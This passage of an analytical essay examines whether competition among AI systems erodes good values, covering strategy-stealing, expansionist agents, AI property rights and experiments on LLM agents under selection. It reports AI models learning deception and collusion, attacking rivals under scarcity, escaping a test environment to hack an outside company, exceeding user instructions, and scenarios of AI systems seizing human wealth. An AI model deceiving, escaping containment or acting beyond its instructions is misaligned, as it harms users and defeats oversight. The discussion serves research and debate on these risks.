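An AI copy that exists for a single afternoon fits the first row, unless the whole family of copies is held responsible for what it does, as Hanson's clans would be. AI systems could also have perfect memories, and Millidge thinks they might read one another's internal states directly, which would make deception very difficult. Reliable inspection would favour cooperation, but it would also reduce the need for values such as loyalty and a sense of honour, which help people trust partners whose minds they can't read.

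**Limited computation.** People follow rules such as "never steal" partly because they cannot calculate the results of each possible theft. Suppose one deal in 1,000 offers a safe chance to steal $100. An agent that never steals gives up an average of 10 cents a deal. The honest agent does better if working out which thefts are safe costs 50 cents a deal, but the thief does better if it costs one cent. Cheaper computing therefore threatens simple moral rules, although the victims can use it too, and a thief must outthink all of them. Millidge leaves open the possibility that AI systems would calculate continually and find that cheating is never worthwhile.

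### Cooperation without friendship

Several readers who replied to the talk objected that a mind able to plan does not need to hold any of these values for their own sake. One gave the example of a child who learns to ask his parents for lifts, then drops the habit almost at once when he grows up and it stops working. Someone who treats cooperation as a useful habit will likewise abandon an ally when the alliance stops being useful. On this view, friendship means caring about the friend, and cooperation follows from that.

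The same reader recalled an argument about curiosity. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that a drive to compress sensory data would lead an AI to do science and make art, because finding patterns lets it describe the world more briefly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected that the AI could satisfy this drive much more easily. For example, it could build a device that encrypts an endless row of zeros, so that they look random, and then reveals the key. The AI could then compress the data almost perfectly without having learned anything. So a drive that leads humans to do science could lead a mind with more options to do something else.

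This objection shows that competition could preserve cooperative behaviour while removing the feelings that people value in it, but it is less clear that competition would do so. If agents can inspect one another, they may prefer partners who are honest by nature to partners who keep recalculating whether honesty still benefits them. Real loyalty would then be a competitive advantage. A calculating agent could try to match it by entering an agreement it could not break. Whether loyalty survived would depend partly on whether loyalty or such an agreement took fewer resources and was easier to verify.

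Bostrom also suggests that if minds can commit themselves permanently to an alliance, a war over resources need not end with the most efficient type in control. Rival coalitions would compete for members, so some minds that valued art or leisure might secure good terms for joining the eventual winners, and their allies could not turn on them afterwards. He thinks this would be a wasteful and risky way to reach safety. But plants and animals cannot make such commitments, so the possibility weakens the comparison with them.

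Other readers asked who would benefit from cooperation among AI systems. Companies have reputations and keep agreements, yet a world of only companies would be worth nothing to most people. Humans cooperate very successfully with one another but have treated many other species badly. Millidge accepted much of this. He replied that competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, but doesn't always, and that cooperation among AIs need not include people.

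AI systems also start from a different point than the first social mammals did. Language models learn about kindness and justice from human writing, and Millidge thinks this gives them a good understanding of such ideals from the start. These values would therefore only have to survive selection in machines, which is a weaker requirement than evolving again from scratch, though a model could understand an ideal without acting on it.

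### Losses that everyone would prefer to avoid

In a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to identify what good values might lose to. He began by separating people's work from their values. A parent who hires a guard supplies the values, and the guard does the work. If AI systems become better than people at every job, human labour will be uncompetitive, but human values could still do well with capable AI systems serving them. This assumes that engineers can make AI systems pursue the goals they intend. Carlsmith granted that assumption for the sake of argument and asked whether good values would still be at a disadvantage.

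He thinks Alexander's essay treats two different problems as one. In some competitions, everyone ends up worse off than they could have been. For example, two countries that fear each other both build missiles, although they would rather spend the money on something else. They could both gain from a treaty they could trust. In other competitions, one side has an advantage because of what it values, so it has no reason to sign a treaty. The table applies this distinction to several of the cases above.

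| Case | Would every competitor prefer to stop? |
|---|---|
| Fish farms without filters | Yes |
| Two fearful countries building missiles | Yes |
| Rats abandoning art to look for food | Only if the foragers miss the art |
| Uploads renting out their mental functions | Only if they wanted to keep those functions |
| A firm that lies without regret against one that refuses to lie | No |

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about cases where everyone would like to stop competing, because better technology should make promises easier to verify and nobody wants such deals to fail. Nintil's examples of unions, cartels and repeated games are cases of this kind. Such deals do not help the art-loving rats if the foragers are happy as they are. Bostrom assumes that at least some people would willingly copy themselves, give up leisure and outsource their minds, and a few would be enough to start the process.

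### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, gives an argument that good values suffer no real disadvantage. He supposes that AI systems with goals people dislike control 1 per cent of the world's resources, and humans control 99 per cent. If the humans split into 99 equal groups, and each copies whatever the AI systems do to gain influence, each group should do as well as the AI systems do, so humans should end up with about 99 per cent of the future. A plan that helps an agent accumulate resources for making paperclips should also help one that wants to make people happy. Both would build the same factories and defend them in the same way, and would differ only in how they eventually used the resources.

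The name comes from the mathematics of games. In some games, an extra move never hurts a player, and each player can use any strategy available to the other. In such games, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make an arbitrary move and then follow that strategy himself.

The assumption requires groups to be patient about spending on what they value. Suppose two equally rich groups earn 10 per cent a year on their wealth. One reinvests everything, and the other spends a tenth of its earnings on concerts, so its wealth grows by 9 per cent. After a century, the concert-goers have about 40 per cent as much as the other group, and after five centuries about 1 per cent. If they had instead saved everything for a century and then spent half their wealth on one festival, they would still have half as much as the other group, and could keep that proportion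 by reinvesting everything again.

Christiano considers a gap of this kind, in which people spend only a tenth of their resources on influencing the long-term future and the AI systems spend everything. The AI systems might then end up with roughly 10 per cent of the influence instead of 1 per cent. He regards this as a one-time loss that does not change the basic argument. That is true if people set the tenth aside and let it grow untouched, but if they draw on it every year, the loss compounds, as it does for the concert-goers.

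So strategy-stealing protects goals better than it protects a way of life. An upload who loves music can compete by working without a break and planning to listen later. Her love of music survives, but she hears none while the competition lasts, and if it never ends, her life is much like that of Bostrom's joyless workers. In Hansson and Stuart's model, selection similarly favoured people who gave the distant future full weight.

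Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true. He treats it as a reasonable approximation and lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important, in his view, is that people may not be able to build capable AI systems that share their goals. Some of the others would remain even if they could:

- Humans need air, food and a stable climate. An AI that needs none of these could threaten to release a plague, and humans could not make an equally frightening threat in return.
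- A group that controls 1 per cent of resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it receives half of it. The majority cannot copy this strategy if it cares about the world.
- Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others. A simple slogan could win converts faster than a subtle ideal.

Carlsmith adds that good agents may refuse to lie or steal, or may find that the most effective strategy involves suffering or tyranny they would never accept. They may also want their successors to share their values. If checking this slows their growth by one percentage point a year, they fall behind careless rivals at the same rate as the concert-goers. The rivals' own goals may change along the way, so no particular set of bad values need win, and the future would be shaped by whatever the unchecked successors happened to want.

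### Agents that value only expansion

Carlsmith's clearest counter-example is an agent he calls a locust, which wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible and has no further purpose for them. Suppose it reaches a new galaxy and can burn nearly everything there to travel slightly faster to the next. An agent that wanted paperclips would hesitate, because it needs the matter to make them, and would gladly agree with its rivals that nobody should waste galaxies this way. The locust would refuse such an agreement because it wants to burn the galaxy. Other agents could copy its strategy only by destroying the resources they were competing for.

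A small difference in speed could matter a lot. A ship travelling at 98 per cent of the speed of light would reach a galaxy 10 million light years away about 105,000 years before one travelling at 97 per cent. If whoever arrives first can keep what they find, the faster type would get nearly everything beyond the starting region.

If defence is easier than attack in space, slower settlers would also be able to keep what they already held. A reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence is easier at about 80 per cent, since an attacker must send its forces across enormous distances while the defender can draw on everything nearby. He therefore thought ignoring locusts would lose perhaps 20 per cent of the future's value. These are guesses about technology that nobody has built. If attack turned out to be easier, peaceful settlers would have to devote substantial resources to weapons,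 whereas an expansionist agent might enjoy building them anyway.

Carlsmith admits that his example is slightly unfair, because he can search through all possible values for one that beats his own. An agent that values only expansion would also have to originate somehow. Someone might build one, but he thinks selection could also produce one gradually. Any agent that begins to enjoy growth for its own sake gains a little on those that regard it as a chore, and its successors may enjoy it a little more. His answer is to prevent such agents from arising or becoming powerful, but he finds the control over others that this would require frightening in itself.

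Carlsmith is unsure how bad a world of such agents would be. They would probably need great intelligence to build spacecraft, solve new problems and compete with one another. If any mind that can model itself and its surroundings is conscious, they would be conscious, and Bostrom's uninhabited society would not come about this way. They might be as varied as plankton. Carlsmith is more doubtful that they would feel pleasure, and he sees little reason for them to be kind to the weak. An audience member pointed out that they might not need to stay intelligent, since a clever agent could release a simple, mindless replicator in each galaxy it reached. Carlsmith replied that such a replicator would do badly against intelligent opponents, but he could not rule it out where there were none.

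## Experiments and market data on AI systems under competition

Researchers have begun to use language models to test whether competition removes values that put their holders at a disadvantage. Most of the experiments are small and use simulated customers or toy economies. In some, the only pressure on a model is to learn to please an audience, while in others, agents that run out of money or energy disappear.

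### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, a title that refers to Alexander's essay, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, they generated competing messages. Another AI model, playing 20 characters with different biographies, commented on the messages and chose between them. El and Zou then trained Qwen and Llama to produce more messages like the ones most characters preferred. In a second version, Qwen and Llama also learned to predict the characters' comments.

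Each trained model then competed against the same model without the training on new material, and a stronger AI model checked the messages for false or harmful content. The table shows results for the second version of the training. A model that had not improved would win 50 per cent of its contests.

| Setting | Model | Contests won | False claims before training | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
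| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one sales pitch, a trained model praised the "soft and flexible silicone" of a watch case whose description did not mention silicone. False claims like this increased even though El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour also became more common in both models.

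Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. El and Zou report that disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189 per cent, which means about three more false posts in every hundred. Llama's deceptive sales pitches rose by 14 per cent, which means three more in every thousand. Their summary pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with a 22 per cent rise in disinformation from Qwen, a different model. Llama's own disinformation rose by 26 per cent.

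It is also unclear whether the false claims helped the models win. Llama won more contests on social media while spreading less disinformation. Under the simpler training, Qwen made 50% more false sales claims than before but sold almost nothing extra. Some of the dishonesty may therefore be a side effect of the training. El and Zou also showed people product descriptions by the trained and untrained Llama, and people preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases. The persuasion therefore worked on real people, but this test did not measure whether the false claims persuaded them.

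In El and Zou's experiments, the trained models gained an average of 3 to 5 percentage points against untrained models, depending on the setting. When the two trained versions competed with each other, the winner led by an average of only 0.2 to 1.6 points. If every seller trained its model this way, most of the advantage would disappear and most of the extra false claims would remain, as in Alexander's multipolar traps.

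*Moloch's Bargain* tests the effects of training models on a score. No model could go bankrupt or multiply, and the only penalty for honesty was losing contests. The simulated customers saw only the messages, so they could not catch a lie, return a product or warn anyone else. A real shop that made false claims about the materials in its watch cases would lose some of its sales to refunds and bad reviews.

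### Bankruptcy and replacement

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) came closer to natural selection. The researchers gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each task. Every agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of one of the five most profitable survivors' prompts.

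In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for a wrong answer. In the other, they paid nothing for mistakes but one unit for every token of text they produced. A third condition had no money, and the researchers replaced two agents at random each round. They ran each condition ten times.

| | Fines for mistakes | Charges for text | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first round | 37% | 37% | 38% |
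| Correct answers, last round | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first round | 312 | 309 | 310 |
| Tokens per answer, last round | 443 | 160 | 383 |
| Final agents descended from the most successful founder | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Showing one's working was a costly value in the second market. An agent that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Agents that guessed lasted longer, and their prompts spread. By the end, prompts in this market contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator", while those in the first market included instructions to double-check calculations. The agents had no memory, and nobody had told them how the market worked or whether their answers were right, so they could not have planned this change.

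Accuracy also rose in the random condition, though the rise could be due to chance. Claude may tend to add advice about careful reasoning whenever it rewords a prompt. If so, about half the improvement in the first market would have happened without selection. In the second market, selection would have had to overcome that tendency, which makes the fall to 10 per cent more striking.

The harsher market also left less variety. In the first market, an agent that answered four out of five questions correctly broke even, and by the end the average agent was earning about 70 units a round. About five of the 20 founders had surviving descendants. In the second market, the average agent was still losing 60 units a round at the end, and in eight of the ten runs every survivor descended from a single founder. This fits the idea that slack protects variety, although the markets also differed in what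 they rewarded.

This experiment is the closest of those here to Hanson's model of copied workers, because it combines scarce money, competition, inheritance and death. But the agents never traded or communicated, and only their prompts evolved. The underlying model did not change, so a better prompt would have restored its accuracy at once. The second market also depended on customers who paid full price for wrong answers. Few people would do that for arithmetic, but Pilgrim and colleagues point out that in some fields nobody checks the work, and that most real AI systems face pressure to use fewer tokens.

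### Cooperation over generations

Selection can also act on how agents treat one another. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), agents played a game in which one could give some of its resources to another, who received twice the amount given. Agents saw information about their partners' reputations. They knew that the best-performing half would survive to the next generation, and that newcomers would devise strategies after taking advice from the survivors.

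Under these rules, giving raises the group's total but can leave the giver worse off than the recipient. Suppose two agents start with 10 units and each may give the other 5, which doubles when received. If both give, both end with 15. If only one gives, that agent ends with 5 and the other with 20. A population of givers accumulates more units, but survival depends on relative scores, so an agent that takes without giving will displace them unless others notice its reputation and refuse to help it.

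As Pilgrim and colleagues summarise the results, cooperation increased over ten generations among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those running on GPT-4o, and did not reliably increase among those running on Gemini 1.5. The same competition produced different values in different models, so what a model had learned beforehand seems to have mattered a great deal. The experiment had no equivalent of random replacement, so the changes could also reflect each model's tendency to rewrite strategies in a particular direction. Donations created new resources, so the experiment tested competition without much scarcity. All three models are now far out of date.

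Pilgrim and colleagues describe two more experiments from 2026. Ying and colleagues let agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. They competed, but each learned for itself and none died out. Tian studied two sellers who received strategic advice from another AI model and learned to coordinate their prices. Such collusion gives sellers slack by taking money from customers, which supports the warning from Millidge's readers that cooperation among AI systems need not benefit people.

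### Agents that must gather energy

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) directly tests how scarcity affects LLM agents. It placed agents on a grid with patches of energy that slowly grew back. Staying still used one unit of energy per step, moving used two, and reproducing used 150. An agent died when it ran out of energy. The agents could see their surroundings and send messages to others nearby, and they were given no instruction to try to survive.

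When energy was plentiful, agents reproduced and shared it. Under extreme scarcity, some models attacked other agents to take their energy, and attack rates exceeded 80 per cent in the most aggressive models. In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a deadly zone, and the share that obeyed fell from 100 to 33 per cent.

The result resembles the end of a small dreamtime, except that the agents changed their behaviour in response to scarcity, whereas Hanson's argument is about which agents leave descendants. Models learn from human writing, which includes many stories of hungry people fighting over food, and they may have reproduced that pattern. A model that treats the grid as a game may also behave differently when its actions have real consequences. The experiment still matters for forecasts of a crowded digital economy, because models that behave kindly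 when resources are plentiful may not do so when resources are scarce.

### The pressure on AI companies

AI companies provide evidence from a real market. A company has slack if it can spend money or time on something its customers do not pay for and still keep up with its rivals.

Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents, a measure of the supply of digital labour, was growing 4.6-fold a year. Computing capacity was growing 2.6-fold a year, and the remaining factor of about 1.8 came from newer chips doing more agent work with the same amount of raw computing. World output, growing at 3 per cent a year, would take about 52 years to rise 4.6-fold.

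In the models of copied minds, incomes fall when the number of minds grows much faster than the economy. It is too early to compare the growth of AI agents with that of the economy, because agents still do only a small part of the world's work, and their numbers can outpace output for years by spreading into new jobs. Chips are also still scarce, and a company with more paying customers than it can serve is not close to subsistence. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month service because it lacked the computing power to serve them.

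Falling prices are better evidence of pressure. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Other estimates vary widely with the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found annual falls of 10-fold to 1,000-fold, and another that found a 24.5-fold fall on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on a harder one. At 13-fold a year, the price of a fixed level of ability halves about every 14 weeks, so a company that stops improving will soon face rivals selling the same ability for much less.

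Falling prices alone do not show that profits are thin, because costs have fallen too. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts annual revenue at about $14 million per employee at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI, more than at any other large technology company. But both companies also spend heavily on computing. Anthropic's spending on it is growing about fourfold a year and approaching an annual rate of $40 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Revenue per employee is high partly because computers do so much of the work.

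Competition has also pushed companies to put off longer-term plans. In late 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT even if that delayed other projects, including advertising and a personal assistant. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* relays a newspaper report that the company might even have to pause its pursuit of human-level AI to survive. This resembles Alexander's account of universities, where constant review makes researchers neglect long projects.

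### Safety measures that cost something

Companies have nevertheless accepted some costs for the sake of safety. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and modify it. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from its training. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores:

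| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts took Moonshot from ahead of DeepSeek to behind it on this test, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over its previous model. The released model also came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test, and many more customers pay for coding than for breaking into software. Moonshot also had political reasons for caution, since the White House had accused it in July of using banned chips. The safety benefit was limited. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a leading closed model released in June, on three new hacking tests.

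OpenAI gave up more when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. The decision was partly ordinary quality control, since customers also dislike being deceived, and a business that gives an agent access to its files does not want it to exceed its instructions. OpenAI also still had a strong product to sell, having released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

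Pauses in training are harder to explain as quality control. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the largest planned runs of one kind of training stayed on hold afterwards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models, with a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. It paused again in September, after further incidents. These pauses show that OpenAI could bear the delay, but a company whose systems have attacked outsiders also has reason to fear lawsuits and regulators.

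Anthropic's delay is a cleaner test because the company says no incident caused it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called this "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A reader's comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), which quotes the announcement, adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' abilities to safety work.

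Epoch AI's price estimate gives a rough sense of how far these measures would set a company back. If prices fall 13-fold a year, they fall by about a quarter in six weeks. OpenAI's monitoring might raise costs by 20 per cent, which would cancel less than four weeks of that decline. A company with a lead of several months can absorb both. AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, so a six-week delay would use up between a fifth and a third of that lead.

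So the leading companies do have slack, but only weeks or months of it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making advanced AI very safe would require many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. On the same day as Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders said that shared safety standards are needed so that more cautious companies do not fall behind, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). Companies with plenty of slack would have less reason to ask for this, although established companies can also favour common rules because they burden smaller rivals.

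### Whose slack it is

All this slack belongs to companies, which own today's AI models and decide how many copies to run. The models' behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what self-owned digital minds would do if they had to support themselves. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents had to cover their costs, but the researchers still decided which agents to copy.

A company's survival also does not show that selection has stopped favouring less careful rivals. Suppose two AI companies start with equal computing power, and one multiplies its power 4.6-fold each year. The other devotes a fifth of its computing to monitoring, so it grows only 3.7-fold. After three years the careful company has about 50 times its original computing power, but its rival has 97 times, nearly twice as much. In practice, the careful company could grow faster if monitoring prevented a disaster or attracted customers who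 want reliable systems. Neither effect is visible in a few years of data, because nearly every company in an expanding market grows.

AI companies' slack may depend on the current boom. Investors are funding much of the expansion in the hope of later profits, and scarce chips let the companies that have them charge high prices. Temporary slack can last a long time. English wages stayed well above their earlier level for generations after the Black Death, and an observer in 1450 could easily have concluded that the Malthusian model was wrong. Evidence from AI companies will be more informative if chips become plentiful and investors start to demand profits. If companies then keep paying for safety measures that customers cannot see, their slack does not depend on the boom.

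## Whether wealth and law could protect uncompetitive values

Someone who lives on dividends can spend her time painting however hard her rivals work, provided nobody takes the dividends away. Such wealth could preserve this freedom even after competition returns. But Bostrom describes two ways that owners like her could still lose, either because rivals take their property or because they keep it while their share of the world's wealth falls.

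Well-enforced property law prevents only the first kind of loss, and it covers only what somebody already owns. Bostrom points out that faster-growing agents would still reach most of the unclaimed matter in space first.

### The saver and the spender

Suppose that capital earns 30 per cent a year and two owners start with equal fortunes. One reinvests everything. The other spends 3 per cent of her wealth each year, a tenth of her income, so her fortune grows by 27 per cent. If returns compound continuously, the ratio of her wealth to his after t years is

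e^(0.27t) / e^(0.30t) = e^(−0.03t).

This falls to one half after ln(2)/0.03, or about 23 years, during which his fortune doubles ten times and hers nine times. If returns compound once a year instead, it takes about 30 years.

| Years | Saver's wealth (start = 1) | Spender's wealth (start = 1) | Spender's wealth relative to saver's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 1,024 | 512 | 50% |
| 46 | 1.05 million | 262,000 | 25% |
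| 100 | 10.7 trillion | 532 billion | 5% |

The last row is only an arithmetic illustration, since 43 doublings would raise today's energy use to roughly the Sun's entire output. But the first row is enough to show that someone can become hundreds of times richer while losing half her relative position.

The speed of the relative decline depends on the gap of three percentage points, not on how fast the economy grows. A value that costs a fixed sum therefore becomes easier to keep as its holder gets richer. If painting costs $50,000 a year, it takes 5 per cent of a $1 million fortune but only 0.01 per cent of a $500 million one, and at the lower rate the painter's relative wealth would take nearly 7,000 years to halve. A duty to give away a tenth of one's income does not become easier to keep in this way.

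Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that savers do not already own everything because, while machines still require workers, accumulating capital lowers its return and raises wages. Full automation would end this effect. They then expect nearly all wealth to end up with people who start rich, save most of their income, take the right amount of risk and stop their heirs from spending the fortune.

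A moderate amount of risk is best for building wealth over time. If an investment is equally likely to return three times the stake or nothing, anyone who stakes everything each year is soon ruined. Someone who stakes a quarter of her wealth each year gains 50 per cent in a good year and loses 25 per cent in a bad one, so one of each leaves her 12.5 per cent richer. In a population of investors, selection would favour moderate risk-taking along with patience, even if nobody had children.

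### When a small share is enough

A falling share of wealth does its owner little harm while goods are plentiful. In *Dos Capital* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz says he would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and freedom from ageing in a world where other people owned galaxies. He would be no worse off if those galaxies never supported the good lives that Bostrom thinks they could, although that would be a loss to the world.

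A shrinking share of the world's wealth can become fatal when resources are scarce. A family might need one unit of energy a year to stay alive and start with a share that buys 100 units. If its share halves every 23 years while the energy supply doubles over the same period, the family can always buy 100 units a year. If the supply is fixed and goes to the highest bidder, the family can buy only one unit a year after about 150 years. After that it cannot buy enough to survive, even though nobody has robbed it or broken a contract.

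The family would be safer if it owned a solar farm and some land instead of shares, because it could use the power itself, however much others would pay for it. It might also grow rich, since land and energy would earn a rising share of all income as machines multiplied.

A tax on land could remove the protection that owning it provides. Trammell and Patel note that taxing land, unlike taxing machines, neither reduces the amount available nor drives it abroad. But if the tax approached the rent that a robot factory would pay, a family using its land for a garden would have to sell. To keep the garden, the family would need enough political power to hold the tax down, as well as legal title to the land.

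### Robbery, drift and free riding

Bostrom gives three reasons why markets might fail to protect people who live less efficiently. The first is robbery, which could be a coup, a series of small thefts, or laws that favour the robbers. Inefficient people could rob their rivals too, but because they are less productive, Bostrom expects them to lose more than they take.

The second is a change in values. If one heir in ten in each generation comes to prefer growth to every other use of money, and nobody changes back, fewer than half of the original fortunes will still support the old way of life after seven generations. The converts' fortunes will also grow faster. Bostrom suggests that an uploaded mind could guard against this by giving a trusted copy of itself authority to reverse any change to the original's character that the original would not have approved beforehand. Human families already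 use trusts that limit what heirs may spend. Trammell and Patel expect such trusts to become more common because, when nobody can earn a living by working, a family that squanders its fortune can never recover it.

Bostrom's third reason is free riding. A million people may all want music-loving minds to exist in the distant future. Each knows that her contribution would make almost no difference, so she spends her money on something else, and the music-lovers disappear. All of them would have preferred a rule that made everyone contribute.

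### Whether humans would keep their capital

Human ownership would leave many people unprotected even if the law never changed. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The richest 1 per cent hold 54 per cent of the public shares that American households own, and the poorer half hold 1 per cent. If wages disappeared, most people would depend on welfare, charity or relatives. Mowshowitz thinks the economy would be so rich that a very small tax could support them all, if people still had the power to collect it.

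In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge doubts that even the rich would keep their position. He compares humanity with the European aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, yet lost its dominance within one or two centuries. The most valuable capital changed from farmland to factories and railways, which newcomers understood better than landlords did. An investor today can buy a fund that holds every large company, but no fund holds every start-up, where much of the growth occurs.

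Millidge adds that small losses compound. If the original owners lose 1 per cent of their share to newcomers in every round of investment, they lose half of it after 69 rounds, and at 10 per cent they lose half after about seven. He thinks the real loss per round is much higher than 1 per cent, and that rounds come faster when growth is fast. Owners may also lose control before they lose ownership, because managers know far more about a business than its shareholders do, and AI managers would widen that gap.

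One reader of Millidge's essay observed that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, and another replied that this counts only the families that survived. A more important objection is that humans might keep most of their capital if AI systems faithfully served their owners. The owners would then be like aristocrats whose industrialists and workers were all devoted to enriching them. Millidge expects people's lives to improve for a long time while their share shrinks.

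Mowshowitz argues more simply that human owners would lose out. If AI systems are allowed to own property, those that pursue returns single-mindedly will earn the most and end up with nearly all the capital. If humans still held a large share, the AI systems might agree to seize it, as majorities have often seized the wealth of groups without power. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea.

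Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* (2026) that such a seizure would be against the AI systems' own interests. Alaska's wealth is about a trillion dollars, and the other 49 American states could take it by amending the constitution and sending an army. He thinks they refrain mainly because every other owner would then wonder who was next, and people would stop working and investing. Hanson made the same argument in his 1994 article, with the example that short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but blond people might then be next.

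Assadi's argument requires many AI systems that cannot fully trust one another, but it does not require humans to be useful or AI systems to like them. He says it would fail if a single system quickly overtook everyone else, or if AI systems could coordinate perfectly. He also thinks humans would be in more danger from a separate AI society that met them suddenly than from AI systems that had developed within human firms and courts.

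History supports him less than he suggests, because owners can sometimes limit a seizure to one group's property. In the 1530s Henry VIII took the monasteries' land and sold much of it to the gentry, whose estates remained secure. The monks owned a great deal, produced few soldiers and had few powerful friends. Many of them did receive pensions after losing the land.

Assadi would reduce the danger by letting AI systems earn wages and own property, so that they too would lose if the law collapsed. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to reach a similar conclusion in the *Virginia Law Review*. They argue that under present law humans and AI systems each do best by disabling the other, whatever the other side does, although both would lose heavily in the conflict. Letting AI systems make contracts and hold property would give both sides something to gain from peace. Assadi notes that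 their argument assumes AI systems will want to buy human labour, whereas his does not.

Giving AI systems property exchanges one of Bostrom's two kinds of loss for the other. AI systems without property have little reason to defend the law. Owning property gives them less reason to rob humans, but it also lets them legally save, invest and become richer than humans. A human owner who cares only about a comfortable life might accept this exchange, but someone who wants human values to guide most of the future would not.

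Other critics ask who would enforce the owners' rights. *Against the permanent underclass* argues that rich humans would need a monopoly on force to remain a permanent elite, and questions how they could secure one. If AI systems supplied the police and the army, the owners would depend on the systems they were supposed to control. Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people might keep some influence because technology would let many of them cause great damage. A reader answers that a disease threatens people much more than it threatens machines, and that a state that feared such attacks would have reason to keep fewer people.

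### Taxes, subsidies and limits on copying

Bostrom considers whether a society could prevent ruthlessly efficient minds from appearing. Careful checks could eliminate almost all copying errors, but minds also change as they learn, acquire new abilities or join with others, and some people alive today would gladly give up leisure to multiply. Preventing every such change might require stopping everyone from experimenting. He therefore prefers to change incentives by taxing the efficient ways of life that threaten others and subsidising those worth preserving. Unlike a ban, this would allow efficient methods to be used for the tasks where they help most.

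A flat wealth tax would not by itself close the gap in growth between the saver and the spender. If both pay 3 per cent of their wealth, their fortunes grow by 27 and 24 per cent, the same gap as before. To close it, the tax must fall more heavily on the saver, or the government must give the proceeds to the spender. A law that made everyone spend at least 3 per cent of their wealth would also work. Trammell and Patel discuss such a rule, and American charitable foundations already face a similar one at 5 per cent. Mowshowitz objects that it would cause enormous waste and that nobody could define spending clearly enough.

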